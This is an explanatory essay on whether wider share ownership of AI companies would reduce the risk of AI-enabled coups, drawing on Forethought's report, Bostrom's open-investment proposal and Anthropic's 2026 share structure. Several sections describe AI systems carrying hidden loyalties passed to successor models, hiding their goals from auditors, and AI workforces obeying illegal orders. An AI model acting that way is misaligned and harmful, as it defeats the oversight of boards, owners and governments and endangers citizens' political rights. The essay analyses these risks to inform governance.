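# Does spreading the ownership of AI companies reduce the risk of AI-enabled coups?

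## What an AI-enabled coup is and how share ownership could bear on it

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In a military coup, officers use troops to push out the government. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state strips power from the courts, the legislature and other checks until nobody can overrule the leader. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes state power illegitimately, using advanced AI where earlier plotters needed human supporters.

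Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report for the research institute Forethought. They were concerned with AI systems far more capable than those available at the time, which would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They expected the plotters of such a coup to be heads of state, military officials or leaders of the organisations that build the most advanced AI.

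Many of those organisations are companies, so spreading their ownership more widely could act as a safeguard. The shares might go to investors across the world, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed, or to the public through a government fund, or to employees. A handful of people might then find it harder to misuse a company that belongs to millions. That depends on what a plotter needs from other people and on what a share lets its owner do.

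### Why plotters have needed other people

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though hardly any in mature democracies. Some involved very few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson explained such results with the work of Naunihal Singh, who wrote *Seizing Power*. Soldiers who face a coup mostly want to be on the winning side and avoid killing their countrymen, so the plotters try to convince all soldiers that the coup has already won. They capture the radio station and announce a believable victory, and the lack of visible resistance seems to confirm it. A minority can win this way even when most of the army prefers the old government, because none of those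 soldiers knows what the others think.

Still, plotters depend on other people. Ten soldiers can win only if thousands of others stand aside, and the new ruler then needs officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back after discontent spread through society. The need for supporters is a greater obstacle in a mature democracy, where soldiers expect one another to refuse to take part. Advanced AI could remove this need. Davidson and colleagues trace the danger to three risk factors.

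One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Human soldiers can refuse a general's order to surround parliament, but robots would refuse only if their makers had trained them to. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country rushing robots into service during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The robots would then obey some illegal orders. Their loyalty would not have to be hidden, since a commander-in-chief can claim that the office carries a right to obedience.

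Another is the secret loyalty, a hidden disposition deliberately built into an AI system to serve one person or group. The system appears ordinary until it acts on that loyalty. Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive whose company has handed its research over to AI could tell those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Each generation would then do the same to its successors, until the loyalty reached the software that armed forces use. By the time of their report, researchers had already trained models to hide their goals, though the deceptions were crude and easy to find. Later auditors may have more difficulty, because they may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting or may never get to see the training data.

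The last factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, which Davidson and colleagues roughly quantify. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) to perform about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matched the brain's efficiency, the company could have the equivalent of between one million and ten billion human workers, but without families to go home to or contact with journalists.

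It then matters a great deal who inside the company commands the AI systems. Employees have had access to the newest models because their work required it. Once AI does the research, executives could keep the best models to themselves and cite security as the reason. The gap between those models and the ones available to everyone else might grow quickly. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research.

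These factors reinforce one another. A chief executive with an openly obedient AI workforce can order it to build secret loyalties into AI systems. If only the chief executive has access to the best models, no outsider has the means to find those loyalties.

### The company route and the government route

On the company route to a coup, the plotters run an AI company and have exclusive access to its models by default, because the company built them. They have no right to command soldiers or officials, so they have to secretly build their influence into systems that other people use. In the AXRP interview, Davidson thought this was a serious technical hurdle. A company might plant a secret loyalty that passes every test, but someone could expose it five years later by inventing a better test and running it on a stored copy of the model. Armed forces would also use hundreds of different AI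 systems in complicated combinations, and the plotters would need influence over enough of them.

On the government route, a head of state or senior officers plot the coup. They have to obtain the AI by intervening heavily in its development or buying it from the companies, but they can demand its loyalty openly and call the demand lawful. Davidson saw reasons to think either route was more likely. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, which he called "very made up". He also said that few effective checks constrain the chief executives of AI companies in practice. Shareholders might provide such checks.

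Share ownership can do much more against the company route than against the government route. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's chief executive, so in principle they can remove one who is plotting a coup. They have no such authority over a president. At most, they can have the company withhold its models from the government or supply them under contracts that forbid certain uses. A determined government may then buy from a competitor or use its legal powers against the company. Share ownership could even increase the risk on the government route, since a government with voting shares in an AI company has another way to influence it.

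### From a share to the control of a company

People use "owning" a company to mean several different things. Economic ownership is the right to a share of the company's profits and value. Voting control is the power to elect or remove directors and decide other matters put to a shareholder vote. Operational control is the practical ability to direct the company's staff, models and computers day to day.

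A person can have one of the three with little or none of the others. A saver whose pension fund holds shares has a little economic ownership and probably never casts a vote. Some companies issue dual-class shares, which are two or more kinds of share with different numbers of votes, so a founder can hold most of the votes while owning a small part of the company's value. A senior engineer with the right passwords has some operational control without owning anything.

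Under company law, shareholders have only indirect control over a company's AI models. They elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. The chief executive directs the staff, who train and run the models and manage who may use them. Shareholders' influence therefore has to pass through the board, the chief executive and the staff, and it can be lost at any step. The shares may carry no votes. The directors may owe their seats to the executive they supervise, or may know only what that executive tells them. Shareholders also usually meet only once a year, and a plot could develop in weeks.

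AI most weakens the last step in the owners' control of a company, where people carry out the board's decisions. When a board dismisses a chief executive today, the dismissal takes effect because guards stop the person at the door, engineers revoke their passwords and the bank refuses their signature. If AI systems had replaced most of those people and answered to the chief executive personally, the board's resolution would still be legally valid but might not change who controls the data centre. Automation lets a chief executive do without the employees who enforce the owners' decisions, just as it lets a coup plotter do without soldiers.

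Economists have long recognized that owning a company differs from running it. Adam Smith warned that managers of other people's money would not watch over it with full care because, as the reference publisher EBSCO recounts, they neither receive the benefit of that care nor suffer the losses from its absence. The classic treatment came from two Americans, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, Means (1931) pointed out that ownership, as customarily understood, includes both an interest in an enterprise and power over it. People had seldom distinguished the two because the same person usually had both, but a child who owns a business may have a large interest in it and almost no power over it.

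*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means, 1932) applied the distinction between ownership and control to the large American companies of its day. Means's statistics, as Bratton (2020) notes in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, showed that business was concentrating in big corporations while ownership and control were becoming more separate. Dissent's *The Corporation in America* describes shareholders as effectively passive, with selling their shares as their only real power. Managers may fear losing shareholders' confidence, but this constrains them very imperfectly.

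Tsuk (2005) observed that scholars of corporate law remember the book for the separation of ownership from control, not for the attention it drew to corporate power. In AI companies, the two subjects are connected. The more powerful a company becomes relative to the state, the more important it is that someone can restrain its managers, but owners are less able to do so when shares are spread among many of them.

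### Why small shareholders stay passive

A person who holds $10,000 of shares in an AI company worth $1 trillion owns one part in 100 million. If closer supervision of the managers added 1%, or $10 billion, to the company's value, that person would gain $100. To bring this about, they would have to read the company's filings, judge its directors and win over a majority of the other owners, which would mean more than 50 million people if everyone held the same amount. For most people, $100 isn't worth that much work, and they would gain the same $100 if somebody else did it.

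An investor with 5% of the same company has a $50 billion stake and gains $500 million from the same improvement, enough to pay for many lawyers and analysts. Dispersed ownership, where many owners each hold a small part, therefore has a drawback that its advocates need to consider. If the 5% holder sells the stake to five million people who each buy $10,000 of shares, the number of votes stays the same, but the company loses an owner who had reason to use them.

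Small shareholders have more reason to act against a coup than against ordinary mismanagement, because they are also citizens and stand to lose their political rights, which matter more than their $10,000. People vote in elections even though a single ballot has little effect, so public alarm about a coup might move shareholders who wouldn't act over profits. But if an AI system's loyalty to the plotters is well hidden, there will be no alarm to prompt them. Citizens without shares also have just as much to fear from a coup, so the difference share ownership makes is to give people a vote in the company, if their shares carry one.

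Small shareholders also don't always have to organise themselves. Activist investors buy a stake in a company, criticise its leaders and seek the other owners' support. Fortune (2025) quotes the leadership adviser Ram Charan as saying that activists "almost always get some support from investors to unseat" the people in charge. Scattered owners therefore seem less helpless than the passive stockholders of 1932.

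Shareholder activists may be less able to stop a coup than to correct poor financial performance. They look for companies that could earn more, and published accounts contain much of the information they need. A company whose leaders were close to seizing a state might be reporting record profits. Activists also need votes, and they cannot win enough of them where a founder's dual-class shares carry a majority.

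### Two ways that spreading ownership could help

Spreading ownership could let shareholders stop a coup plot early, by voting out the directors or pressing them to dismiss the chief executive. Who holds the votes matters more than how many shareholders there are. A founder who runs the company and holds most of the votes supervises himself. Moving those votes to outsiders creates a check on him, and may do so whether the outsiders are five large funds or five million households. The funds could act more easily than the households, but a plotter could also bribe, threaten or recruit them more easily.

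Spreading ownership could also change who gains from a seizure of power. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that as AI replaces workers, less income goes to wages and more to the owners of capital. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies then loses a selfish reason to keep its citizens prosperous. Citizens who owned part of those companies would still have an income, which they could use to pay for lawsuits, newspapers and opposition parties. That could make a country harder to seize, even if shareholders never voted or learned of a plot.

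Economic ownership would matter most if a company took power without a coup in the usual sense. Davidson and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their main analysis. In their scenario, an AI company with a lasting monopoly outgrows its country. It would earn trillions of dollars, grow faster than everyone else and lawfully buy most of the nation's resources, until it was effectively the government. Its shareholders would then come close to owning the country. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised, Hadshar warned that gradual processes such as rising economic inequality could be just as dangerous as deliberate grabs for power.

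The economic argument is weaker against a plotter who breaks the law, because shareholders rely on courts to enforce their claims, and whoever has seized the state can command the courts. They may cancel the shares, tax the dividends away, or keep paying them to holders who stay quiet. Leaders with a small stake in the company may also be more tempted to seize power than leaders with a large one, because they gain less from its lawful success. And before the seizure, a company that gains influence over a government may well be making its shareholders richer, which gives them a reason not to look closely at what it is doing.

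### Five questions to ask of any owners

Whether a particular group of owners could block a coup comes down to five questions.

1. Do they have votes that bind the leaders? Owners without such votes can complain or sell, and the leaders can carry on.
2. Would they know of a plot? Nobody votes against a plan that the managers, or a secretly loyal model, have kept hidden.
3. Would they know in time? A warning is little use once the plotters control the decisive systems.
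4. Would they want to stop it? Some owners may expect to profit, some may sympathise with the plotters, and some may leave the effort to others.
5. Would anyone obey their decision? A vote to dismiss a chief executive needs people, or machines, that will act on it.

The block fails if the answer to any of the five questions is "no", so it can be unlikely to succeed even when each "yes" is likely. If each question had an 80% chance of a "yes" and the answers were independent, the chance of five would be about 33%. Real answers are surely not independent, since owners with strong votes can also demand better information. Few historical cases bear on all five questions.

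Davidson and colleagues want to spread power over AI, but wide shareholding is not among their main recommendations. They would divide authority over AI development, and access to the strongest models, among several independent parties, and add limits on use and oversight inside the company. Within companies, they favour strong, independent boards and a continuing say for employees even after AI could replace them. Their proposals mention shareholders only in an appendix of candidate rules for AI systems. One rule would forbid the systems from helping executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. This would protect whatever powers a company's owners already have, however many owners there are.

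## The proposal to open AI companies to investors worldwide

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) makes the fullest argument for spreading the ownership of AI companies. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems capable enough to transform the economy, the labour market and national security. Bostrom proposes that companies should build these systems, that people anywhere should be able to buy shares in the companies, and that the host government should regulate the companies without taking them over.

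Preventing coups was only one of Bostrom's aims. He also wanted to share the profits more fairly, reduce rivalry between states and propose something that governments and companies might accept. He compared his proposal with a national project like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and with two kinds of international body. One was modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the other on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that ran communications satellites. When he republished the paper in August 2025, he called his model "basically the status quo" and said he had no great confidence in it. Much of the proposal's practical use is as an argument against nationalisation.

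### What the proposal contains

Bostrom illustrates the idea with an imaginary American company, AGI Corp, whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Individuals, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) buy them, and the first sale spreads them widely. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit humanity hold a significant portion. Governments, religious organisations and charities could also buy shares for people too poor to invest, and let those people decide how to vote the shares.

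Foreigners could buy shares too, including the citizens and governments of rival powers, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. In an interview with GULAN Media (2026), Bostrom described Chinese investment in American AI companies, and American investment in Chinese ones, as a partial form of cooperation that states might find feasible. There could be several classes of shares with different numbers of votes. Anyone in the world might be able to buy ordinary shares, while shares with more votes could be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI.

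Under the company's charter, directors would meet more often than is usual in a large corporation and have their own resources for internal oversight. The host government could still block dangerous products, halt development until the company met safety standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. Because AI might advance faster than legislators can write rules, Bostrom also suggests that the company meet regularly with a government task force, or that officials work inside the company.

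In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreign owners to sell. The company could make seizure harder by keeping some data centres and copies of its models abroad. Bostrom also sketches a system that would let several countries jointly disable the company's chips.

In June 2025, AI companies met these conditions only in part. Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, though insiders held the controlling votes, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. Bostrom says a company might avoid the stock market because it would have to disclose more, come under whistleblower rules, face activist investors and perhaps weaken its founders' control. The direct cost of compliance is around $100 million a year, which is little for a company worth hundreds of billions.

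The features of a stock market listing that founders dislike include much of what would help owners discover a plot and act on it. A listing could therefore reduce the risk of a coup even if the number of shareholders made no difference. But Bostrom is willing to give up some of these safeguards to get companies to list. He suggests special share classes for founders, waivers from regulators, and even a listing in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands to minimise disclosure. Each concession would make wide ownership easier to achieve but would also make it a weaker check on a coup.

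### The argument about coups

Bostrom discusses seizures of power in only a few passages, but together they make an argument that starts from existing law. Judges, investors and officials already know how to apply property and company law, whereas a new institution for AGI would have no track record. In the August version, Bostrom added a comparison with international agreements. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946. American courts also let a later statute override a treaty. Shareholders have better protection, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign owners can sue to enforce it.

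He admits that this protection has sometimes failed, as when the government cancelled gold clauses in contracts during the Great Depression and when Japanese Americans lost property because the government interned them in the Second World War. Both happened in national emergencies, and an emergency would also give a head of state the best excuse to seize an AI company.

Politicians, officials and wealthy families who own shares in the company lose money if a government expropriates it, so they have a personal reason to object. Bostrom compares this to multinationals that bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with uncertain rule of law. On the government route to a coup, such owners could be a real obstacle to a president who wants to take over the company. But they would be defending their investment, so a president who let the company keep paying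 dividends and asked only for models that obeyed him might meet much less resistance from them.

Finally, Bostrom argues that his model creates a "dual veto", because both the company and the government have to agree before something can proceed, whereas a national project needs only the government's support. He also expects a company embedded in civil society to be more open than a project run by the security services. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it after Roosevelt's death.

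The dual veto works best against a president who needs the company's willing help. It is weaker where the government can compel that help, and Bostrom himself describes how the Defense Production Act lets a president require companies to accept and prioritize government orders. It fails if the president and the chief executive are plotting together. If the chief executive attempts the coup alone, the government may have no decision to veto, because a chief executive who trains a secret loyalty into a model won't ask for permission.

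A reader asked what would happen if one company tried to take over the world with its AGI. Bostrom replied that the host government could guard against this, for example by watching AGI companies closely, and that a government laboratory might attempt the same thing. He did not cite the shareholders as a safeguard. He therefore relies mainly on the state to stop a plot by company leaders, but he also wants the state to give up some of its power over the company. A government could still order AGI Corp to stop work, but if the leaders ignored the order, the data centres abroad that protect honest shareholders from expropriation would also protect the plotters.

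### What the Gini comparison leaves out

Bostrom claims that his model would distribute both gains and influence more equally than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for global wealth is about 0.89. Standard databases have no figure for stock ownership, but Bostrom estimates that it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, because financial assets are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares and about 35% of all wealth.

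For the national project, Bostrom assumes that all Americans, who make up 4.2% of the world's population, have equal stakes and nobody else has any. The Gini coefficient is G = 1 − 2B, where B is the area under a curve that plots the share held by the poorest fraction p of the population, as p goes from 0 to 1. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. B is therefore the area of a triangle, ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, and G is 0.958, or about 0.96. By this measure the national project is more unequal, even on an assumption that Bostrom considers generous to it.

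Comparing Gini coefficients is reasonable for judging who would profit, but it is a poor guide to how few people could outvote the rest. In the imagined national project, a majority would need just over half of all Americans, or 2.1% of the world's people. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and if shares are more concentrated than wealth, they probably own more than half of the shares. So about 1% of humanity could hold a majority of shares, about half as many people as a majority in the national project would need, even though that project has the higher Gini coefficient.

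The coefficient is also nearly the same for a democracy as for a dictatorship. If one person took over the national project and kept everything, it would rise only from 0.96 to almost 1. The risk of a coup depends much more on how few people can direct the AI without anyone being able to stop them. That group might be a dozen people, whether in a government project or in a company with a hundred million shareholders.

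### A thousandth of the shares and a third of the votes

In Bostrom's illustration, AGI Corp has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. He doesn't say how many of each there would be, so suppose the company issues 900 million Class A shares, 90 million Class B shares and 1 million Class C shares, each with the same right to profits.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of the equity | Part of the votes |
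|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 900 million | 1 | 900 million | 90.8% | 32.1% |
| B | 90 million | 10 | 900 million | 9.1% | 32.1% |
| C | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 million | 0.1% | 35.7% |

If the company were worth $1 trillion, the Class C shares would be worth about $1 billion and carry almost 36% of the votes. The other owners would need to cast more than a billion votes to defeat the Class C holders, which is over 55% of the votes the others have. If they cast only half their votes, the Class C holders would win. With 1.8 million Class C shares instead of 1 million, the Class C holders would have as many votes as everyone else combined, with less than 0.2% of the equity.

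The effect of the 20% limit per country also depends on whether it applies to equity or votes, which the proposal doesn't specify. A fifth of the equity, about 198 million shares, would carry 7% of the votes if a country's investors held only Class A shares, but 72% if they held every Class B and Class C share and made up the rest with Class A. To stop one country from dominating the company, the limit would have to apply to votes.

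Bostrom would like votes as well as profits to be widely distributed, but he also suggests giving Class C shares to founders and other "key parties". If the chief executive holds these shares, they remove most of the check that outside owners could provide. If an independent charity held them instead, it could lead a vote against the chief executive without first organising millions of people. An extreme version is the golden share, which gives its holder a veto over certain decisions. Bostrom notes that a government's golden share can amount to soft nationalisation.

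Even when every share carries one vote, a few institutions cast many of the votes, because most savers own shares through funds and the fund managers usually vote on their behalf. Bostrom cites a 2017 estimate that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500. He compares this to representative democracy, where citizens also delegate decisions to a smaller group.

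Comparing fund managers to elected representatives is rather generous, because citizens choose representatives to make political decisions and can remove them at an election, while savers choose a fund for its fees and returns. Most savers have probably never asked how their fund would vote on dismissing a chief executive. Still, three large managers can act together more easily than millions of savers, though a plotter could also put pressure on them more easily.

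The same managers would also vote at rival AI companies. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the same funds own nearly every large company in the world. Shareholders in five AI companies may therefore provide far fewer than five independent checks. However, a manager with shares in the whole economy has more to lose from a coup that enriches one company and ruins the others.

Special share classes would weaken these institutions too. If the three managers held a quarter of the Class A shares in the example and no other shares, they would have 8% of the votes. Few investors are prepared to use the votes they have. As Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Caldecott (2026) wrote in *What do investors believe about AI?* that few investors had worked out their beliefs about AI, which would help them decide how to vote. Yet seven companies heavily involved in AI already made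 up about a fifth of the MSCI World index, which tracks shares across developed countries.

### Rewards for founders, diverted resources and shareholders' motives

Readers of the August version raised several objections, and Bostrom answered many of them. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the risks of AI, objected that the plan would legitimise enormous rewards for the founders and early investors of AI companies, who Dai thought had made the future more dangerous. Dai had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the danger. Dai recalled that investors like this would have had no votes, because their money would have gone into a vehicle whose manager voted for all of them.

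Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. Governments could still tax the highest incomes more, for instance with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. Only taxes approaching 100% would contradict his model. This answers the complaint about money fairly well, but heavy taxes on a founder's income would not reduce the founder's votes. Another reader proposed diluting or redistributing the existing owners' shares so that a few early stakeholders would not hold most of the votes. That would do more to prevent a coup, but founders would have strong reason to oppose it, and Bostrom's proposal is meant to be acceptable to them.

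A reader also objected that people who direct a company can make it serve them at the expense of its other owners. Economists call it tunnelling when executives divert a company's money or assets to themselves. The reader's example was developers who influence a superintelligence to benefit themselves over everyone else, including the other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials, university heads and charity executives also misuse their positions, so the objection counts against his model only if the problem is worse in companies. He suspected that the answer would depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to be in charge.

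A government project would not remove the problem, but shareholders' long experience of catching executives who steal from them would give them very little help in detecting a secret loyalty in an AI model. Ordinary tunnelling, in which insiders divert a company's assets to themselves, leaves traces that owners can look for, such as missing money or a contract with the chief executive's cousin. A secret loyalty might add almost nothing to the cost of training a model, in which case the accounts would look normal.

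The same reader worried that the profit motive leads people in companies to act against the public interest. Bostrom had partly anticipated this worry. He argued that AGI could affect shareholders' lives so deeply that they would care about more than their returns, and that a company could register as a public benefit corporation, whose directors pursue a stated public mission alongside profit. He also expected governments to forbid harmful ways of making money.

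The argument that shareholders would resist a coup to protect their wider interests applies less clearly to foreign shareholders. An American shareholder who helps to stop a coup in Washington is protecting her own right to vote, while a shareholder in Seoul has less to lose, and a rival state's investment fund might even welcome the turmoil. The plotters' police could not easily arrest foreign owners, but a president facing a shareholder revolt could denounce it as foreign interference and might have legal means to weaken it. Bostrom notes that when the US government reviews foreign investments on security grounds, it can restrict the investors' voting rights and access to information.

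### Whether a company can govern political power

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) contains a more basic objection. If AI progress became so fast that the first organisation to build AGI could dominate everyone else, that organisation would effectively be a world government. Boards and shareholder votes exist to manage a business, and nobody designed or tested them for controlling political power. A chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or ignore them once the AI was powerful enough. Even if the shareholders kept control, the largest of them would be ruling over people who had no say.

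Spreading the shares more widely helps with the last of these dangers. If billions of people held equal votes in a company that ruled the world, it would be something like a democracy. Wider ownership does little about the other dangers, because a chief executive with a loyal AI workforce can ignore a billion owners as easily as ten. Bostrom intends his model for the period before superintelligence and expects that governance may have to change fundamentally afterwards. That change would still require somebody to hand over power, and the owners would need to be able to insist on it when the chief executive needed them least.

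For these reasons, Forethought favours a project led by governments, preferably several democracies, though it describes its conclusions as weakly held. It also considers private companies the least likely of the candidates to become a world government, because a state starts with far more physical force than a company, can monitor it, and can take it over if it grows too powerful. Bostrom's commitments against expropriation would weaken that last protection. His proposal and Forethought's therefore conflict most over whether a government that can seize an AI company is more dangerous than a company that no government can seize. Bostrom's proposal is more attractive than Forethought's if the president is more likely to plot a coup than the company's chief executive, and less attractive if the chief executive is more likely to.

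The number of companies also matters. Bostrom is neutral between having several AGI companies and having a single leader. In the single-company version, governments would help AGI Corp gain a large lead by giving it subsidies and tax breaks, obstructing its competitors' access to chips, and not enforcing competition law when it buys them up. They might also make it illegal for anyone else to build AGI. Bostrom considers this version because a company without close rivals can slow down to test its safeguards, while one in a tight race may lose its lead by doing so.

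He maintains that his model discourages extreme concentrations of power equally well with one company or many. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) also compares the options, and rates the concentration of power as low with one company, very low with several and high in a Manhattan-style project. These judgements concern who would own and regulate the companies. But the single-company version deliberately creates exclusive access to the strongest models, which is one of the main risk factors for an AI-enabled coup, and adding even ten million shareholders would not make up for the lack of competitors.

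## Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing: many owners, few votes

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anyone with a suitable brokerage account can now own part of a leading AI developer, roughly as Bostrom had proposed. The initial sale was open to the public in the United States, Japan, Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Britain and parts of continental Europe. The new shareholders have a claim on the company's future profits, but they cannot outvote its founders.

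Anthropic (2026) announced that the public sale raised about $93.5 billion, from 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Nearly $2 billion of that went to the seven co-founders, who sold some of their own shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, paid another $26 billion for shares without a general vote. Citing the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees. It intends to spend part of this on compute, so besides adding many owners, the sale will give Anthropic's leaders much more computing power to direct.

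The shares in the public sale make up about 8% of the company. According to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*, individual investors received less than a fifth of the shares on offer, or under 2% of the company. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. The table is based on the descriptions in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus.

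| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
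| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside owners, hold Class N shares. Amazon has about 14.6% of the company and Google about 13.4%, stakes worth roughly $160 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Owners of that size have good reason to watch the managers, but neither can vote for directors. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so these shares would gain those votes only if Amazon and Google sold them. Both companies also have some influence through their contracts to supply Anthropic with computing power.

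The co-founders' company holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote. That vote covers almost everything shareholders decide except the trust's board seats. If Anthropic issues more Class A shares, the founders' votes grow in proportion, so selling shares to the public cannot dilute their voting power.

The founders also each own about 240 million Class A shares, together about an eighth of the company, and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that they could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote.

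No founder controls that vote alone. Unless a majority of the founders agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A chief executive who wants the 50.1% therefore needs the support of three other founders while all seven remain.

The founders' vote ends once their company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the vote becomes easier to control as founders leave. If only three remained, two of them could decide how to cast a majority of the general vote.

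### The trust that elects most of the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, though one of those four seats needs an additional approval. The general vote elects the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board between them.

The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last one year and can be renewed without limit. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the prospectus. The four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They hold no equity in Anthropic,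 and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors.

A plotter can't buy these trustees' votes on the stock market, and the trustees won't get richer if a coup raises the share price. But there are only four of them, so a plotter has few people to deceive, recruit or frighten. If the trust makes all its decisions by majority, as it does when appointing trustees, two of the four could stop it from acting.

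The trustees may also know little about what happens inside the company, since they have no authority over daily management or strategy. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that before the listing Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice could expose an executive who was handing Claude to an accomplice elsewhere, but it would be much less useful against one who kept the model in the company and trained a secret loyalty into it.

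The trust's powers have no end date, but they can change. At first, a large enough majority of stockholders could overrule the trustees. People who helped design the trust explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that this power protected investors, and that the required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. Critics thought the stockholders' power made the trust too weak. According to AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

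By October 2026, Anthropic's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust without the trust's consent. loops inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees would vote through their Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Public shareholders can't overrule the trust on their own, because the founders have more votes than all of them combined in any general vote.

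Founders who wanted to get rid of an obstructive trust would therefore have to win over their staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and many of them would probably notice and speak up if something was badly wrong. Their vote would be a much weaker safeguard once AI had replaced most of them.

### If every public shareholder voted against the founders

Suppose a newspaper reports, some years from now, that the company's chief executive is building a secret loyalty into models that the armed forces use. Every public shareholder believes the report and votes against management at the next annual meeting, but the founders believe the chief executive's denial and vote together for management.

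Even if every Class A share were voted against the founders, they would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. The real margin would be wider because the founders also own about 1.66 billion Class A shares, out of a total that can't be much more than 9.5 billion excluding Amazon's and Google's shares. With those 1.66 billion shares voted on the founders' side, the result would be roughly 59% to 41%. Anthropic's outside shareholders would therefore lose even if they voted unanimously, whereas the outside owners in the earlier AGI Corp example could defeat the Class C holders with a little over 55% of their own votes.

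Public shareholders would be outvoted in the election of the three directors chosen by general vote, on a resolution asking for an independent investigation, and on any attempt to abolish the founders' share. They would not vote on dismissing the chief executive, because the board decides that. Delaware law, which governs the company, gives Class A holders a separate vote on charter changes that would damage the particular rights of their class. They could use it to block some changes, but not to start an inquiry. In its filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic tells Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

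The founders might disagree with each other. If three backed the chief executive, three opposed him and one couldn't decide, the Class F share would follow the Class A vote. The public would win that vote because it holds more than four-fifths of the Class A shares, but it would then control only three of the seven board seats.

The trust could do far more. If the trustees believed the newspaper, they could replace any of their four directors who hesitated, without waiting for the annual meeting or persuading any investors. Four directors are a majority of a full board, so they could normally suspend the chief executive, hire outside investigators and order the staff to preserve copies of the models.

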